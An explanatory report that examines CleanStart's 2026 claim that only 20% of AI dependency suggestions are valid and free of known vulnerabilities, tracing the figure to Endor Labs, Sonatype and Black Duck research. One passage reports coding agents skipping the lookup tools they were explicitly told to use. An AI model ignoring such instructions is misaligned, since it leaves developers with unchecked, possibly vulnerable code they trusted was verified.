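# CleanStart's finding that only 20% of AI dependency suggestions are valid and free of known vulnerabilities

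## What can be wrong with a software dependency that an AI suggests?

On 17 November the software security company CleanStart (2026) published *State of Software Dependency Trust 2026*, which found that only 20% of tested AI-generated dependency suggestions were valid and free of known vulnerabilities. To count as valid, a suggestion had to name a version that existed, according to the trade publication CiOL.

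### Packages, registries and versions

A dependency is outside software that a program needs in order to run. Developers rarely write their own code to fetch web pages or encrypt files, because someone else has usually already written a library that does it. Developers publish libraries as packages in public package registries, where anyone can download them. Python has PyPI, JavaScript has npm, Java has Maven Central and Microsoft's .NET has NuGet. Together the four handle 9.8 trillion downloads a year, according to figures from the software supply-chain company Sonatype in Techzine's *AI hallucinates in 28 percent of dependency upgrades*.

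Every release of a package gets a version number, which in many projects has three parts, as in 2.31.0. By convention, a new first number means that existing programs may break, and a new last number means a small fix, but each project decides its own numbering. Old releases usually stay in the registry after newer ones appear. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* that requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, has over 50 published versions. A developer can still install a version that the maintainers replaced years ago, along with its flaws.

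A project lists its dependencies in a file called a manifest. In Python this is often `requirements.txt`, with one package per line. If the line is just `requests`, the installer normally takes the newest release. `requests>=2.31.0` allows version 2.31.0 or any later one. `requests==2.31.0` pins the dependency, so everyone who installs the program gets the same release. Engineers like pinning because it makes results repeatable, but any flaws in the pinned release also stay in the program until somebody edits the line.

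When a language model writes code, it often writes these version numbers too, either in a manifest or in a comment beside the line that loads the library. Developers who accept the code also accept the version numbers, often without noticing that they had a choice of version.

A package that enters a program only because another package needs it is called a transitive dependency. According to CiOL, CleanStart's report gives an average of 1,180 open-source components per audited commercial application, about 64% of them transitive. One suggested line can therefore bring in packages that neither the AI nor the developer named, and checking only the named version will miss any flaws in them.

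### Four questions about one suggestion

Suppose an AI assistant adds a pinned dependency to a manifest. A careful reviewer would ask:

1. Does the package exist?
2. Does that version of the package exist?
3. Does that version have a known vulnerability?
4. Does that version work with the code?

A registry lookup shows whether a package and version exist. Checking for known vulnerabilities requires a separate database, and checking compatibility requires trying to install and run the package. CleanStart's 20% figure covers only version existence and known vulnerabilities. An invented package fails the existence check because it has no versions. Since the figure excludes compatibility, the share of suggestions a developer could use unchanged may be lower than 20%. The figure describes dependency suggestions in particular tests, and CiOL rightly warns that it does not mean 80% of AI-written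 code is unsafe.

A model can make up a package name, or it can confuse the name that Python code imports with the name in the registry, which is often different. For instance, Python code loads an image library with `import PIL`, but the package's name on PyPI is pillow.

Wrong version numbers were more common than wrong package names when Wang and colleagues tested ten language models on PinTrace, their benchmark of Python programming questions. Of 2,998 version strings that matched no published release, 2,757 were hallucinated versions, meaning invented numbers that follow the package's usual style. The other 241 were cases of name confusion, some of which came from gaps in the table that the researchers used to translate names, taken from the community-maintained pipreqs project.

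CleanStart's recurring example is `opencv-python==4.8.0`, a plausible version number that doesn't exist. The package provides OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, for Python. Its releases have four-part numbers, and the real ones are 4.8.0.74 and 4.8.0.76. Since `==` asks for exactly 4.8.0, the installer finds no match and stops. (`opencv-python>=4.8.0` would have worked, because the four-part releases count as later than 4.8.0.) Two of the ten models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B, made this mistake 16 times each, and Qwen3.5-397B made it 14 times. The developer learns of the error as soon as the installation fails.

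### When a version has a known vulnerability

In a case that Wang and colleagues describe, a model received a task that required cryptography, a Python library for encryption. It wrote code that looked correct and specified `cryptography==41.0.3`. That version exists on PyPI and installs without error, but it has seven known CVEs, and the developer gets no warning of them during installation.

A CVE number is a public identifier for one security flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program has issued them since 1999. Whoever finds a flaw reports it to an organisation authorised to assign numbers, often the maker of the affected software. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the organisation decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, defined as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.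 If it does, the organisation assigns a number and must publish a record within 72 hours of making the number public. The record must identify at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw. The rules favour assigning a number in doubtful cases, so a CVE number does not always indicate a serious flaw.

To check a suggestion, a tool must turn that record into a list of affected releases. This was surprisingly hard to automate, according to OSV's *Frequently Asked Questions*, because older ways of describing products did not match the names and version numbers that registries use. OSV is an open database that gathers advisories from several sources and stores them in a format that uses those names and numbers. Anyone can query it with a package name and version to get the known vulnerabilities.

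One of the flaws in cryptography 41.0.3 shows how the matching works. The OSV database's record for CVE-2023-49083, *PYSEC-2023-254* (2023), describes a bug in two functions that load security certificates from a particular file format, which can crash the program that calls them. The record gives 3.1 as the version that introduced the flaw and 41.0.6 as the version that fixed it, and lists all 42 affected releases. Version 41.0.3 is on the list, so a lookup for it returns this CVE.

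Many flaws also have a severity rating, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical. The score depends on how an attack works and what harm it can do. TuxCare's *CVE-2023-49083* (2023) gives the certificate bug 7.5, which is High. An attacker can easily exploit it over a network without an account or help from a user. The attack can crash the program, but it doesn't reveal or alter any data.

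The US government's National Vulnerability Database, which publishes many of these scores, warns in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". How much danger a vulnerable version brings depends on the program that uses it. For example, the certificate bug poses little danger to a program that uses cryptography only to encrypt files and never loads a certificate in that format. Tests like the one behind the 20% figure still count the version as vulnerable, because they check only the version.

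Severity ratings are also becoming less complete. Sonatype found that 65% of open-source CVEs had no score from the national database, as Techzine reported. In April 2026 NIST, the agency that runs the database, stopped trying to analyse every CVE and said it would add scores and product lists only to those that meet certain criteria. The rest still go into the database, labelled "Not Scheduled", according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026). Tests that count only High and Critical CVEs therefore need another source for the missing ratings, while tests that count any known CVE don't need ratings.

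A bigger difficulty in measuring AI suggestions is that whether a suggestion is safe can change over time. Version 41.0.3 of cryptography, released on 1 August 2023, was itself a security fix, as the changelog in HZDR's *Bump cryptography from 41.0.2 to 41.0.3* records. The package includes a copy of OpenSSL, a separate encryption library, and the copy in earlier releases had known flaws. Seven weeks later, OSV's *GHSA-v8gr-m533-ghj9* (2023) flagged 41.0.3 as well, because its newer copy of OpenSSL had turned out to have flaws of its own. On 27 November, the developers released 41.0.6 to fix the certificate bug, as *PyCA cryptography 41.0.6 released* (Kehrer, 2023) announced. Pinning 41.0.3 was therefore good advice in early August 2023 but is a mistake in new code today.

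Known vulnerabilities are accumulating faster. The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by 14 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code for flaws with AI. It also finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed steady. Because the number of known flaws keeps rising, any figure for suggestions "free of known vulnerabilities" needs a date. The seven CVEs for cryptography 41.0.3 come from a February 2026 snapshot of OSV's data that Wang and colleagues used, and a later snapshot could give a different number.

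The CVE Program does not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a package written from the start to steal passwords may have no CVE number. It could then pass a test that looks only for CVEs.

### Whether the version works with the code

A suggested version can exist and have no known vulnerabilities but still not work in the program. Installation can fail because two pinned packages need incompatible versions of a third. It can also fail because the language has changed. Python 3.12 removed the distutils module, so older packages that need it to install no longer do. In other cases, everything installs but the code calls a function that the pinned release lacks.

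Catching all this takes far more work than a database lookup. Wang and colleagues installed each set of suggested packages together in a fresh environment and ran an automatic checker for missing functions and mismatched types. On a second set of tasks, which came with tests, they also ran the code.

Compatibility can also conflict with security. The obvious fix for a vulnerable version is to upgrade, but a newer version may have renamed or removed something that the code uses. An assistant may suggest an old release because the code is written in the style of that release. A developer who then raises the version number without changing the code may remove the vulnerability but break the program.

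### Answering from memory and looking it up

How often an AI makes these mistakes depends on whether it can look things up. A chatbot without tools generates version numbers, like the rest of its text, from patterns in its training data. It cannot check a vulnerability database or a list of releases, so when it does not know which versions exist, it predicts a likely one and, as SD Times puts it, "fills in the blank". The models that suggested `opencv-python==4.8.0` in the PinTrace tests worked without tools.

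A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it run commands and call outside services. It can check PyPI to see whether a release exists and OSV to see whether that release has known vulnerabilities, much as a researcher grading its answer would. Developers can connect agents to more tools through Model Context Protocol servers, which Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* describes as links to thousands of third-party tools and integrations. Engineers use "grounding" to mean giving a model current registry or vulnerability data when it makes a suggestion, and Sonatype (2026) calls models without such data "ungrounded."

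An agent that has these capabilities may not use them. Many agents install the packages they have chosen and react to any error. This catches `opencv-python==4.8.0`, because the installation fails and the installer typically lists the versions that exist, so the agent can correct itself in seconds. But `cryptography==41.0.3` installs without an error, so the agent or the developer has to query a vulnerability database, or run a scanner that does, to find its seven CVEs.

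## What did CleanStart report, and which numbers are its own?

CleanStart has a commercial interest in how developers and coding agents choose dependencies. It sells pre-checked software components, including Clean Images, a line of container images (bundles of the software a program needs to run). In July 2026 it launched Clean Libraries, which supplies verified open-source libraries to developers and AI coding assistants (CleanStart, 2026). According to SecurityBrief Asia, the product identifies unsafe or unverified libraries and offers alternatives that get security patches. News that AI assistants usually choose bad versions may be accurate, but it matters who did the measuring because such news helps CleanStart sell this product.

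Other companies probably ran the tests behind the 20% figure. CleanStart's press release describes the report as a synthesis of published audits, surveys, registry data, incident reports and policy sources, and it mentions no test or survey by CleanStart itself. CiOL attributes the 20% to "the referenced tests", so it would be wrong to present the figure as the result of a new CleanStart experiment. CleanStart's year-end report for 2025 also drew on several outside research sources, as Digital Terminal's *Software Supply Chain Attacks Surge in 2025, Redefining Enterprise Security Risks* noted.

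### What the report covers and recommends

CleanStart's November report, subtitled *From Dependency Management to Verified Software Foundations*, has ten parts, and AI-assisted development is only one of its subjects. The report also covers what commercial applications contain, how long companies take to fix known flaws, how industries and regions differ, attacks on the suppliers of open-source code, and projects that depend on very few maintainers.

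CleanStart recommends that companies start with the components they reuse most widely or that matter most to their systems. For each one, it says, a company should decide what evidence to require before use: what the component is, where it came from, whether anyone has tampered with it, whether it has known flaws, who maintains it, and whether it meets the company's own rules. Development teams and their AI tools could then consult the same evidence instead of each team repeating the assessment. CleanStart offers its own products for this and presents them as an addition to vulnerability scanning and software bills of materials, which list a program's components.

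For AI suggestions, CiOL's practical advice largely matches a careful reviewer's four questions, but CiOL also advises developers to confirm a package's source. This advice is sensible, and would be equally so if 60% of suggestions were good instead of 20%.

### Where the figures come from

CleanStart says the report includes full references and a statement of its limitations. The figures below come from the press release and news coverage, which omit those references, so tracing most of the figures means matching them against earlier research.

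CleanStart's main figures match work by three other software security companies. Endor Labs' *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025) reported that one in five dependency versions recommended by AI coding assistants was safe to use. Sonatype's *From Guesswork to Grounded* covers 36,870 upgrade suggestions, and its follow-up, *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, estimates how much risk live data removes. CleanStart's figures on commercial applications match Black Duck's *2026 OSSRA Report* (2026), an annual summary of the company's software audits.

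| Figure in CleanStart's report | Likely origin | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of tested AI suggestions were valid and free of known vulnerabilities | Endor Labs (Plate and Compagna) | Strong inference: same share, same two conditions |
| 27.8% of 36,870 upgrade suggestions named missing versions | Sonatype | Confirmed: CiOL names Sonatype, and the numbers agree |
| Live data cut high- and critical-risk recommendations by roughly 70% | Sonatype | Inference: similar number, different description |
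| 947 codebases, 1,180 components on average, vulnerabilities per codebase up from 280 to 581 | Black Duck | Almost certain inference: these and several other figures agree |
| 17% of components sat outside package managers | Black Duck | Strong inference: matches the company's summary, while its full report gives 16% |
| About 95% of vulnerable downloads in 2024 had a fixed version available | Unknown | No match established |
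| In 40% of 47 leading projects outside npm, a few developers made most of the changes | Unknown | No match established |

Endor Labs may be the source of the 20%, because its definition matches CleanStart's as well as its number. Endor Labs called a version "safe" if it was neither hallucinated nor vulnerable, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive. CleanStart's phrase "valid and free of known vulnerabilities" describes the same two conditions. Neither CleanStart's press release nor CiOL's article names Endor Labs, so the link is an inference. If it is correct, the headline AI finding of CleanStart's November 2026 report was already a year old and describes models from 2025 or earlier.

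The 27.8% comes from Sonatype, which counted 10,235 missing versions among 36,870 suggestions, or 27.76%. CiOL credits Sonatype with the analysis, but in the same article Vijendra Katiyar, CleanStart's co-founder and chief revenue officer, introduces the number with "In our research". Katiyar may have meant the research that went into the compilation, but most readers would take the phrase to mean that CleanStart had tested the suggestions.

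Katiyar's version also leaves out which AI made the suggestions. When Sonatype (2026) announced the result in January, it said they all came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5, working without live data. By March, Sonatype had found that the best newer models invented only about 1 in 16 of their recommendations. Someone who read the 27.8% figure in November would have had no reason to suspect that Sonatype, its original source, had since published a much lower one.

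CleanStart's figure of roughly 70% matches Sonatype's less closely. Sonatype estimated that live data would remove 60–70% of the Critical and High vulnerabilities that remained after developers followed a model's advice. The reduction ranged from 59% to 69%, depending on the model. CleanStart's press release describes a fall in risky *recommendations*, which is a different count because one recommended version can carry several vulnerabilities. The release also attributes the fall to "live registry data", while Sonatype used its own data on vulnerabilities and compatibility as well. A registry lookup alone does not reveal known vulnerabilities.

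A similar number is weak evidence by itself. Secure Code Warrior, which trains developers to write secure code, also reports a reduction of up to 70%, but that result concerns flaws in the code that models write, not dependency versions. The reduction came from giving the models curated security rules. Sonatype is a much better candidate for the source because its study covers the right subject and severity levels, but only CleanStart's references could confirm it.

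### What Black Duck's audits measured

Black Duck inspects commercial software for its customers, often because one company is about to buy another. Its 2026 report covers 947 codebases, each containing all the source code for a product or system. Customers submitted them between November 2024 and October 2025 for 197 mergers and acquisitions and for regulatory and internal reviews. The auditors divided the codebases into 2,843 smaller projects. They read the manifests and compared code fragments and compiled files with a database of known open-source software. The comparison finds components that developers copied in by hand and never listed.

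Black Duck's full report gives the share of those unlisted components as 16%, but its summary gives 17%, as does CleanStart, which probably took the figure from the summary. The other audit figures are the same in CleanStart's report and Black Duck's: 98% of codebases contain open-source software, 64% of components are transitive, 68% are more than two years old and 41% are at least ten versions behind.

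The audited software is not a random sample. Companies had a reason to pay for each audit, and 415 of the 947 codebases came from makers of business software. The figures cover a large, useful set of commercial products, but other software could look quite different.

In the audit, the average number of vulnerabilities per codebase rose by 107% in a year, from 280 to 581, but the median rose by only 32%, from 59 to 78. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* attributes the gap to a long tail of applications with very high counts. The worst codebase had 38,998 vulnerabilities, which alone added about 41 to the average across all 947 codebases.

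Part of the rise comes from Black Duck counting duplicates. If the same vulnerable library appears in ten places in a codebase, the auditors record ten vulnerabilities. When they counted each distinct flaw once, the average rose by 54%, from 154 to 237. The codebases also contained 30% more components than a year earlier.

A change in record-keeping also raised vulnerability counts. In early 2024, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, gained the right to assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own code. The kernel received 290 CVE numbers in 2023 and more than 3,500 in 2024. According to Black Duck, this added hundreds of vulnerabilities to the count for any codebase that depends on the kernel, even if the codebase itself had not changed.

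Over the same period, the share of codebases with at least one high-risk vulnerability fell from 81% to 78%, and the share with a critical one fell from 48% to 44%. CleanStart cautions in its press release that the higher average does not mean many more applications have problems, because the share of codebases with any vulnerability barely moved, from 86% to 87%. But it leaves out the median, which would have shown how much less the typical codebase had changed.

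None of these audit figures measures how well AI chooses dependencies. Black Duck did not separate components that an AI suggested from those that a person picked, and the codebases had grown over many years. The company suspects that AI tools are speeding up the growth in components and files, but it warns that the timing alone does not prove this. The audits provide no evidence that AI suggestions caused the 581 vulnerabilities, though readers can easily get that impression when news stories place the audit figures next to the 20%.

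### What readers lose when a compilation becomes a "study"

Mitchell (2026) lists the 20% figure as one of the "headline findings" near the top of *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk*. Mitchell explains that CleanStart compiled the report from published sources, but gives no source for the 20%. Each statement in the article is fair, but someone reading only the headline and first few paragraphs could reasonably conclude that CleanStart had just tested a set of AI models.

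The worst result of this is false confirmation. An engineer who read in late 2025 that Endor Labs had found one in five AI suggestions to be safe, and a year later that CleanStart had found 20%, might conclude that two groups had independently reached the same result and that AI models had not improved in the meantime. If CleanStart was repeating Endor Labs' figure, there was only one measurement, and it supports neither conclusion.

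The 80% failure rate and the 27.8% rate of missing versions probably come from different companies' research, so the 52-point difference between them does not measure how many suggestions named real versions with known vulnerabilities. The 27.8% comes from a test in which GPT-5 recommended upgrades to existing components. The 80% probably comes from Endor Labs' research, in which 34% of versions did not exist.

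Readers who see only CleanStart's name also can't take into account what other companies had to gain from the findings. The roughly 70% reduction, if it is Sonatype's, compares AI models' advice with a method that Sonatype developed and sells. Endor Labs and Black Duck also sell security tools. These interests don't discredit the companies' data, and companies like these are often the only ones with enough data to do such research.

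A compilation can still be useful. Few software managers would find all these studies themselves, and CleanStart's report puts results on AI suggestions beside data on how companies maintain the components they already have. The two problems are related, since a bad version that an AI adds today may stay in a product for years. The report's references should also let readers find the original research, with its dates, models and definitions. Anyone who wants to quote the 20% should find the original study first and cite whoever measured it.

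CiOL warns that the finding does not mean 80% of AI-written code is unsafe. Code quality is a separate matter, since a program can have serious flaws even if all its dependencies are sound. Secure Code Warrior measured those flaws in more than 15,000 applications it built with AI, and found between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code, depending on the model.

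## How was the one-in-five figure measured?

CleanStart's 20% probably comes from research that Henrik Plate and Luca Compagna led at Endor Labs in 2025. In a short post on 4 November, Endor Labs (2025) reported that 49% of the dependencies that AI agents imported had known vulnerabilities, 34% did not exist, and only one in five was safe. The company has explained much less about how it got these numbers, and they are harder to reconcile than they look.

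### The experiment

Plate and his colleagues chose to study version numbers because, as far as they knew, academic researchers had not yet done so, Plate said in Modern CTO's *The AI Coding Arms Race is Transforming Software*. They ran the test in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter that reviewed the full report. They tested three leading models, with and without tools. The agent accessed the tools through the Model Context Protocol, which appeared in late 2024, so the test took place within the year before the report came out. The suggestions covered packages from PyPI, npm, Maven and NuGet.

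The one-in-five figure describes the runs without tools; with tools, the safe share rose to 57%.

"With tools" meant only that the tools were available. Plate read the exchanges between the models, the agent and the tools, and found that the models often did not call the tools, even though he had told them to in capital letters. At other times they called a tool wrongly and then repeated the mistake.

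Resilient Cyber reported that when the researchers asked for versions without vulnerabilities, the results improved but still included vulnerable versions.

### What Endor Labs has not made public

Endor Labs sends the full report to people who fill in a form. The public summary by Plate and Compagna names the four registries but leaves out most of what another researcher would need to repeat the test:

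| Detail of the test | Publicly available information |
|---|---|
| Coding tool | Cursor |
| Models | Three, unnamed |
| Prompts | Not public |
| Number of suggestions | Not public ("large-scale testing") |
| Registries | PyPI, npm, Maven and NuGet, but not how many suggestions came from each |
| Vulnerability database and date | Not public |
| Transitive dependencies | Not public whether the test counted them |

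The missing prompts may matter most, because a model can write just `requests` and leave the version to the installer. If the prompts required an exact version for every package, the models had to supply one even where they might otherwise have left it out. The test would then show how well models can supply version numbers but overstate how often developers receive bad ones.

Without a sample size, nobody can work out the margin of error. For a share of 20%, it would be about 8 percentage points either way with 100 suggestions and less than 1 point with 10,000. Even a large sample could mislead if it repeated the same few popular packages, because one outdated version that a model had memorised could count hundreds of times.

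The result also depends on the vulnerability database, since one with more advisories will flag more versions. Endor Labs maintains its own database, which customers can query in Cursor through the company's add-on. Plate and Compagna may have used it for the test, but the company has not publicly confirmed this.

It is also unclear whether they checked transitive dependencies, which would have made more suggestions count as vulnerable. Endor Labs' *When AI Imports Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) gives the 49% figure and adds that the vulnerable package is often transitive. The article doesn't confirm that the 49% includes such packages, though its wording could suggest it. If the figure does include them, it can't be compared with results from tests that check only the version a model names.

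### Percentages of what?

The researchers also don't say what total each percentage is a share of. The 34% must be a share of all suggestions, because they had to look up every suggestion to find the versions that don't exist. The 49% could be a share of all suggestions or only of the versions that exist.

The difference is large. Take 100 suggestions, of which 34 name versions that do not exist. If 49% of all suggestions are vulnerable, 49 more drop out and 17 safe ones remain. If 49% of the existing versions are vulnerable, only about 32 of the remaining 66 drop out, which leaves 34 safe ones. The same calculation works for 44%, the lower end of the range that Plate gave in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Hidden Dependency Risk of AI-Written Code*:

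| The vulnerable share is a share of | Safe suggestions if it is 49% | Safe suggestions if it is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 100% − 34% − 49% = 17% | 100% − 34% − 44% = 22% |
| Existing versions only | 0.66 × 0.51 ≈ 34% | 0.66 × 0.56 ≈ 37% |

One in five lies between 17% and 22%, so the 49% is probably a share of all suggestions. If it were a share of only the versions that exist, Endor Labs could have reported that about one in three suggestions was safe.

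The company's wording, however, suggests that the 49% is a share of only versions that exist. It describes them as versions that agents "imported", and an agent cannot import a version that does not exist. The news item in Supply & Demand Chain Executive likewise presents the 44–49% as evidence that "even existing dependencies" can be risky.

The simplest explanation is that the wording is loose and all the percentages are shares of all suggestions. The figures could fit the wording as written if some suggestions failed for a third reason, such as unclear origin, which Plate's article lists among the risks that make up the other 80%. If the test had rejected about 14 of every 100 suggestions on that ground alone, the safe share would have fallen from 34% to 20%. But Endor Labs' definition of "safe" does not include a package's origin.

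Missing versions fail to install, so the versions that get into finished programs are mostly real. If 34 of 100 suggested versions don't exist and 20 are real and free of known vulnerabilities, the other 46 are real but vulnerable. A developer who used a registry lookup to reject every missing version would be left with 66, and about 70% of those would be vulnerable, much worse than the 49% in the headline.

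The denominator also determines how much a model would gain from inventing fewer versions. For example, a newer model might invent only 6% of the versions it suggests but choose among real releases no better than before. If 70% of its real versions are vulnerable, 28% of its suggestions would be safe, compared with 48% if 49% are vulnerable.

### Which runs gave 15.5–33.7%?

Resilient Cyber reports that hallucination rates across the three models ranged from 15.5% to 33.7%, "even with the use of tools". Taken literally, this means the whole range comes from runs with tools. But the 33.7% may come from runs without tools, because it rounds to the 34% in Endor Labs' headline, which appears beside a one-in-five figure from such runs.

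The literal reading is hard to reconcile with the 57% safe share. If a model with tools invented 33.7% of its versions and 57% of its suggestions were safe, only about 9% could have been real but vulnerable. That would be a surprisingly large drop from 44–49%, especially as the newsletter says the results were similar for vulnerable and hallucinated versions. The range more likely covers runs with and without tools, with the 33.7% coming from a model without them and the 15.5% from a model that had them.

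This is an inference, and the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out. The 57% might be an average, or it might be the best model's result, in which case another model could have done much worse with the same tools.

The newsletter's phrase about tools may also be a mistake, and the range may show how the three models differed without them. If so, with 15.5% of its versions missing and 44–49% vulnerable, between 35.5% and 40.5% of the best model's suggestions would have been safe, about twice the one in five that Endor Labs announced.

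### How far to trust the figure

The most serious limitation is that all three models predate November 2025. The newer models that Sonatype tested invent far fewer versions than Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did. The one-in-five figure is a poor guide to the assistants developers use now, though it may fairly describe those of 2025.

Knowing more about which versions of a package exist does not guarantee that an agent will choose a better one. *YUL*, a November 2026 paper on a system that makes coding agents use the latest release of each package, warns that agents may still choose outdated versions even when the prompt asks for the newest stable one. *YUL* is about outdated versions, though, which may have no known vulnerabilities.

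Endor Labs' *Hallucinated Packages* (2026), published in September, repeats all three headline figures from the company's earlier results but is unclear about what they measure. The article is about invented package names, and it lists the 34% beside a count of such names by Spracklen and colleagues. The two figures are not comparable, because the original summary applied the 34% to versions. The article's table also credits the 49% to a different Endor Labs report, on malware. These errors don't change the original data, but anyone who quotes the figures from the article will probably repeat them.

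The headline may also combine the worst results of different models. The figures for missing (34%) and vulnerable (49%) suggestions are both at the top of their published ranges. If one model had produced both, 17% of its suggestions would have been safe, and the rise to 57% with tools would have been more than threefold. Endor Labs instead describes a nearly threefold rise from "roughly 20%". With 34% missing and 20% safe, 46% would be vulnerable, which is within the published range of 44–49%, so the 49% may belong to another model.

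Adding the 34% and the 49% together does not give a valid figure for a single assistant. The one-in-five figure may still be valid, because the researchers could have counted the safe suggestions directly. But if they took it from the weakest model, it was not typical even in 2025.

Endor Labs also had something to gain from a bad result. It sells a tool that checks whether the version proposed by an agent exists and whether it has known vulnerabilities, and suggests a better one if needed. The test used the same two conditions to define "safe". In the Modern CTO interview, Amod Gupta, who runs product and design at the company, described taking customers' problems to Plate's team and working with Plate on how to package the solutions.

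CleanStart's commercial interest is a reason to doubt the choices that outsiders cannot see, such as the prompts, the database and which model's results went into the headline. Each of these could have raised the failure rate even if every entry in the data was accurate. The commercial interest is a weaker reason to suspect invented data, because anyone can look up whether a version exists, and false results would be easy to expose if the company published its list of suggestions.

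By Endor Labs' reasoning, many of the suggestions that failed its test for "safe" dependencies would have posed little danger to the programs that used them. Gupta said in the same interview that 90%, and sometimes up to 95%, of the vulnerabilities in open-source dependencies are in parts that the application never uses. The company sells software that finds the few that matter. Gupta's estimate does not mean that 90% of the flagged versions are harmless, since one version can have several flaws.

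## Do other tests find the same failure rate?

No other large test has reproduced Endor Labs' figure of one in five. In PinTrace, the closest comparison, about half of the versions that models gave existed and had no known vulnerabilities. Sonatype tested many more suggestions, but it mainly checked whether versions existed and never published the share that were also free of known vulnerabilities. Both tests found many bad versions. Much of the gap between the results comes from differences in what researchers asked the models to do and how they counted the answers.

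### GPT-5's 36,870 upgrade suggestions

Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) tested GPT-5 on software that companies already had. The researchers took the direct dependencies of business applications from scans made between June and August 2025. For each dependency, they gave GPT-5 the package's name, registry and current version, and asked it which version the team should move to. GPT-5 had to return a version, its confidence and a short reason.

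The model had no live data. If newer releases might exist beyond its knowledge, the prompt required it to "still provide a specific version and explain any uncertainty". In 27.76% of cases, the version it provided did not exist.

Sonatype concedes that production systems might decline to answer when uncertain, so the rate probably overstates how often developers received a missing version.

Every prompt included a real version, the one already in use, so GPT-5 could always have avoided inventing one by recommending no change. In this respect, the task was easier than choosing versions for a new program, where an assistant has no existing version to keep.

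Sonatype's choice of packages may have made the task harder. It included each combination of package and version once, however many applications used it, so an obscure package used in one application counted as much as a popular one used in hundreds. Models probably know less about the releases of obscure packages, so the rate for the packages that developers use most may be lower than 27.76%.

GPT-5's stated confidence turned out to be informative:

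| Stated confidence | Answers | Missing versions | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,359 | 23 | 1.69% |
| Medium | 23,463 | 4,504 | 19.20% |
| Low | 12,048 | 5,708 | 47.38% |

Confidence is less useful as a filter. If a developer had ignored every low-confidence answer, 18% of the remaining answers would still have named versions that did not exist, and the developer would have discarded 6,340 real versions. Accepting only the high-confidence answers would have removed nearly all the missing versions but left the developer with advice on fewer than 4% of the components.

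In Sonatype's table, GPT-5 rated its confidence as high for only 23 of the 10,235 missing versions and as low for more than half. For this type of mistake, the table contradicts Sonatype's warning that ungrounded AI makes dangerous mistakes "with high confidence".

The confidence table shows only whether the recommended versions exist, and a version can exist and still be a bad choice. GPT-5's advice made 345 components less secure, just under 1% of the total. It also recommended version 5.0.1 of color, an npm package that attackers had altered to steal cryptocurrency. On average, though, following the advice made applications more secure. Sonatype did not publish how many of the 26,635 versions that did exist had no known vulnerabilities, so its results can't be compared directly with the 20% figure.

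### Newer models invented less and more often advised no change

The company then gave the same prompt and components to seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026. *Sonatype finds live data beats larger AI models on upgrades* (Williams, 2026) covered the results on 25 March. About 6% of the versions suggested by the best models did not exist, compared with about 25% for the older models. Over the same period, the share of answers that recommended keeping the current version rose from about 17% to about 33%.

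Sonatype's numbers don't fully support its conclusion that the newest models became more cautious without learning which versions exist. "No change" answers rose by 16 percentage points, while invented versions fell by more than 21. Even if every additional "no change" answer replaced an invented version, about 5 points of the fall would be unexplained.

"No change" answers can't name an invented version, so it also helps to exclude them. Among the answers that proposed a different version, the invented share fell from about a third to about 9%. Both calculations are rough, because the "no change" rates are approximate and describe groups of models. But they suggest that the newer models could either identify more real releases or better detect when they couldn't.

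About 93–95% of the "no change" answers were for clean components. This result is only partly due to the models, because they were repeating versions that companies had already chosen. Some answers were also easy, such as the one for the npm package object-keys, which had gone so long without a new release that there was nothing to upgrade to.

The remaining 5–7% included serious mistakes. Four models advised keeping versions of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, that had a flaw allowing an attacker to run code on the server without logging in. Sonatype used vulnerability data from February 2026, so a model could also fail because of a flaw that researchers discovered after its training.

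The "no change" results put limits on the missing figure. If a third of the newest models' answers were "no change" and at least 93% of those were clean, then at least 31% of all their answers named an existing version with no known vulnerabilities, even if every upgrade they proposed was vulnerable. The upper limit for the best models is about 92%, after subtracting the invented versions and the vulnerable "no change" answers.

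The same calculation for GPT-5 gives a range of about 16% to 71%. CleanStart's 20% is therefore possible for GPT-5, but too low for the newest models on this task.

The true share within those limits depends on how good the upgrades were, and some were bad. Three models suggested upgrading vLLM, a program for running language models, from version 0.4.0 to 0.6.3, which raised the number of Critical and High vulnerabilities from 5 to 16.

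The totals for all the upgrades do not narrow the range, because one version can have many vulnerabilities. Sonatype's charts also give different totals for what seems to be the same measure. In one chart, the newest models leave about 4,100 Critical and High vulnerabilities after a team follows all their advice. In the next, the totals for the seven models range from about 10,830 to 14,325. Claude Opus 4.6 is among the best models in the first chart, while GPT-5 is the best in the second. Sonatype may have counted each distinct flaw once in the first chart and every occurrence in the second, but it does not explain the difference.

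### How PinTrace worked

PinTrace resembles the Endor Labs test more closely, because Wang and colleagues checked both whether the suggested dependencies exist and whether they have known vulnerabilities. They also published their code and data, so other researchers can repeat the test.

The researchers started with 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help. Each question had an accepted answer containing Python code that used at least one outside library. They chose the questions to keep a few popular libraries from dominating, and the final set covers 267 libraries. Even so, the data-analysis library pandas appears in 142 of the 1,000 tasks.

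Ten models answered each question in two formats. In the "explicit" format, the model wrote the code and a `requirements.txt` file with a version for each dependency. In the "inline" format, it wrote the version in a comment beside the line that loads the library, as in `import requests # version==2.31.0`. The first format is typical of organised projects, and the second resembles the short pieces of code people share in chats and notebooks.

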